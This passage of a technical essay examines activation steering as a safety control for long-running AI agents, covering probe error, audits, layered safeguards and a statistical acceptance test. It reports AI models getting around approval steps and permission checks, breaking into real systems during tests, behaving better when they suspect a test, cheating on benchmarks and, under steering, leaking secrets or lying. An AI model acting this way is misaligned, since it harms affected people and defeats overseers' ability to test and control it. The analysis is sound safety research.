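where $\hat e_0$ is the error that the probe reported at the start and $m_0$ is the amount by which the true value exceeded the reported one at that point. A push of one unit changes the probe's reading by $g_E$ and the true property by $g_T$. (This $\rho$ is a mismatch between the two responses, unlike the reading $\rho$ above.)

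Suppose the probe correctly measures an error of 1 at the start, but each push changes its reading twice as much as it changes the model's honesty. Then $m_0 = 0$ and $\rho = -0.5$, so the controller stops with half of the true error left. If the push changes only the reading, $\rho = -1$ and the whole error remains. Testing the probe on fresh examples beforehand wouldn't reveal either problem, because that test involves no steering.

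Erramilli checked the full version of the formula on 12 small transformers trained to compute a number from two yes-or-no inputs. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final errors, even though the networks weren't linear. To apply the formula to honesty, an experimenter would need, at least in a test, true values to compare with the probe's readings while the steering is on.

A probe that is slightly wrong can also do more harm as a run gets longer. Suppose it reports an error of 0.1 on neutral text, however honest the agent is. With CTRL-STEER's constants, the accumulated term adds 0.05 to the dose at every step and reaches the limit of 20 after 400 steps. The experimenter could cap that term or let old errors fade, but would then lose some of the correction for an agent that is really drifting. The boundary between honest and dishonest readings may also need resetting inside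 an agent scaffold, as the dose does.

A second language model could read the agent's text and score its honesty after each step. Steering can affect that score only by changing the text. But the second model can make mistakes, and a fluent lie about something it can't check would be scored as honest.

For some claims, the log of the agent's tool calls is a better sensor. If the invoice agent reports that it renamed 300 files and the log shows 297, the report is wrong, and no change to the agent's activations can hide the error. The controller could set the next dose by how often the agent's reports have disagreed with the log. But the log can't show whether the agent left out a doubt or misstated its reasons. It also exposes a false report only after the agent has made it, so a controller that relies on the log can't ensure that the agent never lies to its user.

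## Deciding how far to rely on steering for long-running agents

A steered agent that behaves well for 900 steps can still go wrong at the next one. How much that matters depends on what the steering is for. In research or an audit, a failure spoils a finding. If steering is one safeguard among several, a failure leaves the others with more to catch. If steering is the main thing keeping an agent's goals acceptable, there is no other safeguard to prevent the consequences of a failure.

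### Steering in an audit

In an audit, researchers can use steering to test how a model would behave if it believed something else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gives a detailed example. Mythos 5 often recognises tests without mentioning it, so its good behaviour in a test might not carry over to real use. Anthropic made three vectors related to being tested or watched and subtracted each from the model's activations in 200 simulated scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned being tested in them. The steering strength was 0.01 times the typical magnitude of the activations, low enough that the text hardly got worse. In each scenario, another model played the user in a conversation. Anthropic breaks down the effects of steering by kind of misbehaviour, not by conversation length.

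One vector came from descriptions of agents that act differently when someone is watching. Subtracting it made Mythos 5 mention tests less often and misbehave modestly more, mostly by accepting authorization it couldn't verify and by getting around approval steps. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often raised a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway in its answer. But five control vectors, made from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had effects on misbehaviour "of comparable or smaller magnitude". Part of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the vector represents.

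If the vector doesn't remove the model's suspicion of being tested, the model's behaviour stays the same, and the developer wrongly concludes that it would act just as well unobserved. Anthropic counts the limited changes in behaviour under steering among its reasons for trusting its tests, so such an error could influence a release. Someone could catch the error by measuring the suspicion in other ways while the steering is on. Anthropic has three such measures, but they agree with one another only weakly.

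An audit therefore needs evidence that the vector changed the belief and that meaningless vectors don't have the same effect. It needs evidence about 1,000-step runs only if its conclusions cover runs that long.

Anthropic also steered a different version of Mythos 5 on coding tasks taken from its training. Subtracting vectors that represent being graded made the model less likely to announce that it had followed instructions or to flag minor choices as judgement calls. The code seemed to change little, though Anthropic didn't measure other effects.

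Such experiments are becoming more important. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the newer system card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

### One safeguard among several

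When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter users' requests and steer the model, without telling them, to avoid helping them develop competing frontier models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours after a massive negative reaction. Flagged requests now go openly to another model, Opus 4.8. When steering is hidden, users who get poor help can't tell why and so can't report a fault. The episode doesn't show whether the steering worked.

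That safeguard was meant to limit what users could do with the model, not to keep an agent's own goals in check. For the second purpose, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on alignment assessments, monitoring of the models' work, and barriers such as sandboxes, code review and classifiers that block actions. It doesn't list steering among those barriers.

Steering could still be worth adding to such a set of safeguards. The harm from a failure would then depend on how much the other safeguards catch, so the evidence has to show that steering prevents failures they would miss, without weakening the other safeguards. For instance, if a monitor reads the agent's activations, steering can change the reading without changing the behaviour. If it reads the agent's text, steering can remove the signs it is meant to detect, as when the model steered toward desperation cheated in a calm tone.

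Combining safeguards makes it more likely that someone will notice a failure, but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which unsteered Claude models broke into real systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts uncovered three. The fourth happened in January but wasn't discovered until August, because the search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

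### The main means of control

If steering were an agent's main control, it would have to work in situations nobody had tested, and a failure might leave no trace until someone was harmed. One result from OpenAI makes relying on steering in this way seem more feasible. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one narrow topic can make it malicious on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after such training. The feature that fell the most is normally most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply, and OpenAI called it the "assistant persona" feature. Adding it back at every token brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, with incoherence also below 1%.

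OpenAI tested only replies to questions, not agent runs. It steered at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of the activations and measured coherence, but not whether the model could still carry out a task. The researchers also knew what had gone wrong, because they had caused it, and they had an unaffected model for comparison. If a model picked up bad goals during its ordinary training, there might be no unaffected version to help researchers find the missing feature.

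The same method can make a model worse. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B made from 270 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing verification by a script and the other describing evaluation by a human. Steering toward script verification made the model more likely to kill someone or leak company secrets in two agent scenarios, and to give answers it knew to be false. Steering toward human evaluation mostly had the opposite effect, but it also increased sycophancy and made the model cheat more on ImpossibleBench.

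The tasks ranged from single questions to whole text-adventure games and coding tasks of up to 110 minutes. In the games, steering toward the script increased killing and power-seeking but reduced deception. On 100 coding tasks, success rates didn't differ significantly between the two steering directions. The coding score is a bit unreliable, because in 6% to 15% of attempts the agent looked up later versions of the code that contained the solution. The longest runs measured ability, so they don't show whether the worse behaviour seen in the games would last for two hours.

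Looking at the vector wouldn't have revealed the danger. A reader compared it with a vector for being ruthless instead of ethical and got a cosine similarity of only 0.02. The reader also found that the prompts varied two things at once, who did the grading (a script or a human) and what earned a good grade (correctness or overall quality). When the reader separated them, harm in the agent scenarios followed what earned a good grade, while cheating followed who did the grading.

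Comparing the reader with a random vector of the same length gives a more troubling result for agents. The first figure in each cell is for steering toward the human, and the second is for steering toward the script. These two directions have no meaning for the random vector.

| Vector and strength | Killing | Leaking | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading, 0.1 | 54% / 88% | 72% / 88% | 87.0% / 82.3% |
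| Random, 0.1 | 66% / 72% | 78% / 62% | 84.1% / 85.1% |
| Grading, 0.3 | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 88.1% / 79.6% |
| Random, 0.3 | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 85.3% / 85.7% |

At the higher strength, the random vector hardly affected truthfulness, but the leak rate differed by 46 points between its two directions. This result comes from one random vector, in a test that the reader called rushed. Still, anyone who checks a vector's side effects only by asking the model questions could miss a large change in the agent's actions.

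### Arguments for relying on steering, and replies

Steering vectors take little work to make, which is the usual argument for using them. The grading vector, for example, required 270 pairs of prompts and no retraining. But the right steering strength can change whenever the agent's scaffold changes, so each change requires new tests, and tests of long runs use a lot of computation.

An operator can also turn steering off mid-run by setting its strength to zero, which isn't possible with a trained disposition. This is useful in experiments and makes a faulty safeguard easier to withdraw. It is less useful for a running agent, because text the agent wrote while steered stays in its context, and turning steering off doesn't undo actions such as deleting a file.

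Steering also works without the model's cooperation, since the vector is added to the model's state even if the model ignores instructions. Capable models can sometimes return to their task under steering, but they have done so rarely enough that this advantage still has some value. A bigger difficulty is that the vector only influences the model, which still works out what to do. In the blackmail test, for example, strong steering toward anger led the model to expose the affair instead of using it for blackmail. An uncooperative model might likewise find a harmful action that is compatible with the steering.

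The main argument against relying on steering is that people want agents to run for much longer than researchers have tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, about 16 times the limit for the steered coding tasks. A supporter of steering can reply that a lack of tests doesn't show that steering fails on long runs, and that some effects lasted through 20 turns of conversation. That reply is a good reason to run longer tests rather than skip them.

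The other two objections are that the right steering dose shifts and that steering has side effects. Recalibrating the dose inside the scaffold largely answers the first objection. The side effects have no similar remedy because nobody can list them all in advance, though supporters can fairly reply that training has side effects too.

### Is alignment training any better?

Alignment training, which adjusts a model's weights to make it behave well, also generalises unevenly. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test, which improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised much better, and cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team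 priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The consequences can be serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. It had received alignment training and had behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in audits before its release.

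Training still has the better record on long tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored during internal use. Some failures must have escaped the monitoring, and a long run contains many completions, so the rate per run could be higher. But this rate was measured on real work, and there is no comparable measurement for steering. Developers are also extending their tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but says the testing "still has limits".

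Unlike a fixed steering vector, training can teach a model to act differently in different situations. But steering is faster, since an operator can apply it the same day a problem appears. It can serve as a temporary correction while developers prepare better training.

Sometimes it's enough to read the activations without changing them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe another model's activations in words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Anthropic used the same method on Mythos 5 during a long session of optimising code. Tiredness came up repeatedly in the descriptions as the model decided to stop, but never in the model's own text. The method sometimes invents details,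 so it's better suited to alerting a person than to deciding how strongly to steer. A false alarm takes up some of that person's attention, whereas a badly aimed steering vector can change what the agent does.

### An acceptance test for 1,000 steps

Suppose a company wants to steer the invoice agent to ask before renaming files on jobs of about 1,000 steps. If the agent renames a file without asking, someone can change the name back, but nobody can restore a file that it deletes or overwrites without permission.

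The company first runs practice jobs in the scaffold it plans to use, chooses the vector, layer and dose, and then keeps them fixed. It prepares 300 new jobs on copies of real folders. The agent does each job four times: with steering, without it, with a written instruction instead, and with a random vector that disturbs the model's predictions as much as the steering vector does. Using twenty random vectors, each on 15 jobs, is safer than using one. This makes 1,200 runs, or about 1.2 million steps.

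The software scores each step from the log of tool calls, because an agent's account of its conduct is unreliable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that Mythos 5 often carried out attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. They also advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated. The software therefore counts a deleted file even if the agent wrote that the folder was probably fake.

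Now suppose that a fraction $q$ of all runs contains a deletion or overwrite without permission. The chance that $n$ independent runs contain none is $(1-q)^n$. If this is 5% or less, a clean test is good evidence that the true rate is below $q$:

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

For $q$ = 1%, this gives 299, so 300 clean runs bound the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. Rarer failures need many more runs, and so does a test in which one failure occurs:

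| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |

The company has to set the number of runs in advance. If it repeats the 300-run test until a batch has no failures, an agent that fails in 1% of runs has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

Short tests can't replace the full runs. Testing 300,000 separate steps would give the same bound for a 1,000-step run only if step 900 were as safe as step 1, which is what the company needs to find out.

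An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs still has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. At a failure rate of 1%, a company that runs 100 jobs a day would lose files about once a day. A separate approval step that catches 95% of such failures would lower the 1% upper bound to 0.05%, which would take about 6,000 clean runs to establish for steering alone. This assumes that the approval step works just as well on the failures that steering misses. These figures favour using steering as one safeguard among several, because 300 clean runs are too few to justify relying on it alone to prevent an irreversible loss.

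The bound also assumes that the scoring software catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, 300 apparently clean runs bound the true failure rate at 1.25%. The company can test the software by planting known failures in old logs. If it finds all 50 of 50 planted failures, it probably misses fewer than 6%.

Test awareness could matter much more. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If the invoice agent were also five times as likely to fail when it didn't suspect a test, a 1% bound on its failure rate in the test would mean a bound of about 5% in real use. The test jobs should therefore look like ordinary work, and the company should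 monitor the agent's first real jobs as closely as the test jobs.

These results should stop deployment:

| Measure | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Files deleted or overwritten without permission | It happens in any of the 300 steered runs |
| Questions before renaming | The agent asks before fewer than 95% of renames in the last 200 steps |
| Jobs completed | The results are compatible with steering costing more than 5 percentage points |
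| Random vectors | They increase questions about as much as the real vector |
| Written instruction | It works as well, with fewer side effects |

The 95% and 5-point limits are examples, and the company should set its own before seeing any results. With 300 runs per condition and a success rate near 90%, chance alone can shift the difference in completion rates by about 5 points either way, so the steered agent would have to complete about as many jobs as the unsteered one to pass.

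The company should also stop the agent if it deletes a file without permission in real use. Before returning the agent to use at a higher dose, the company needs 300 new clean runs at that dose.
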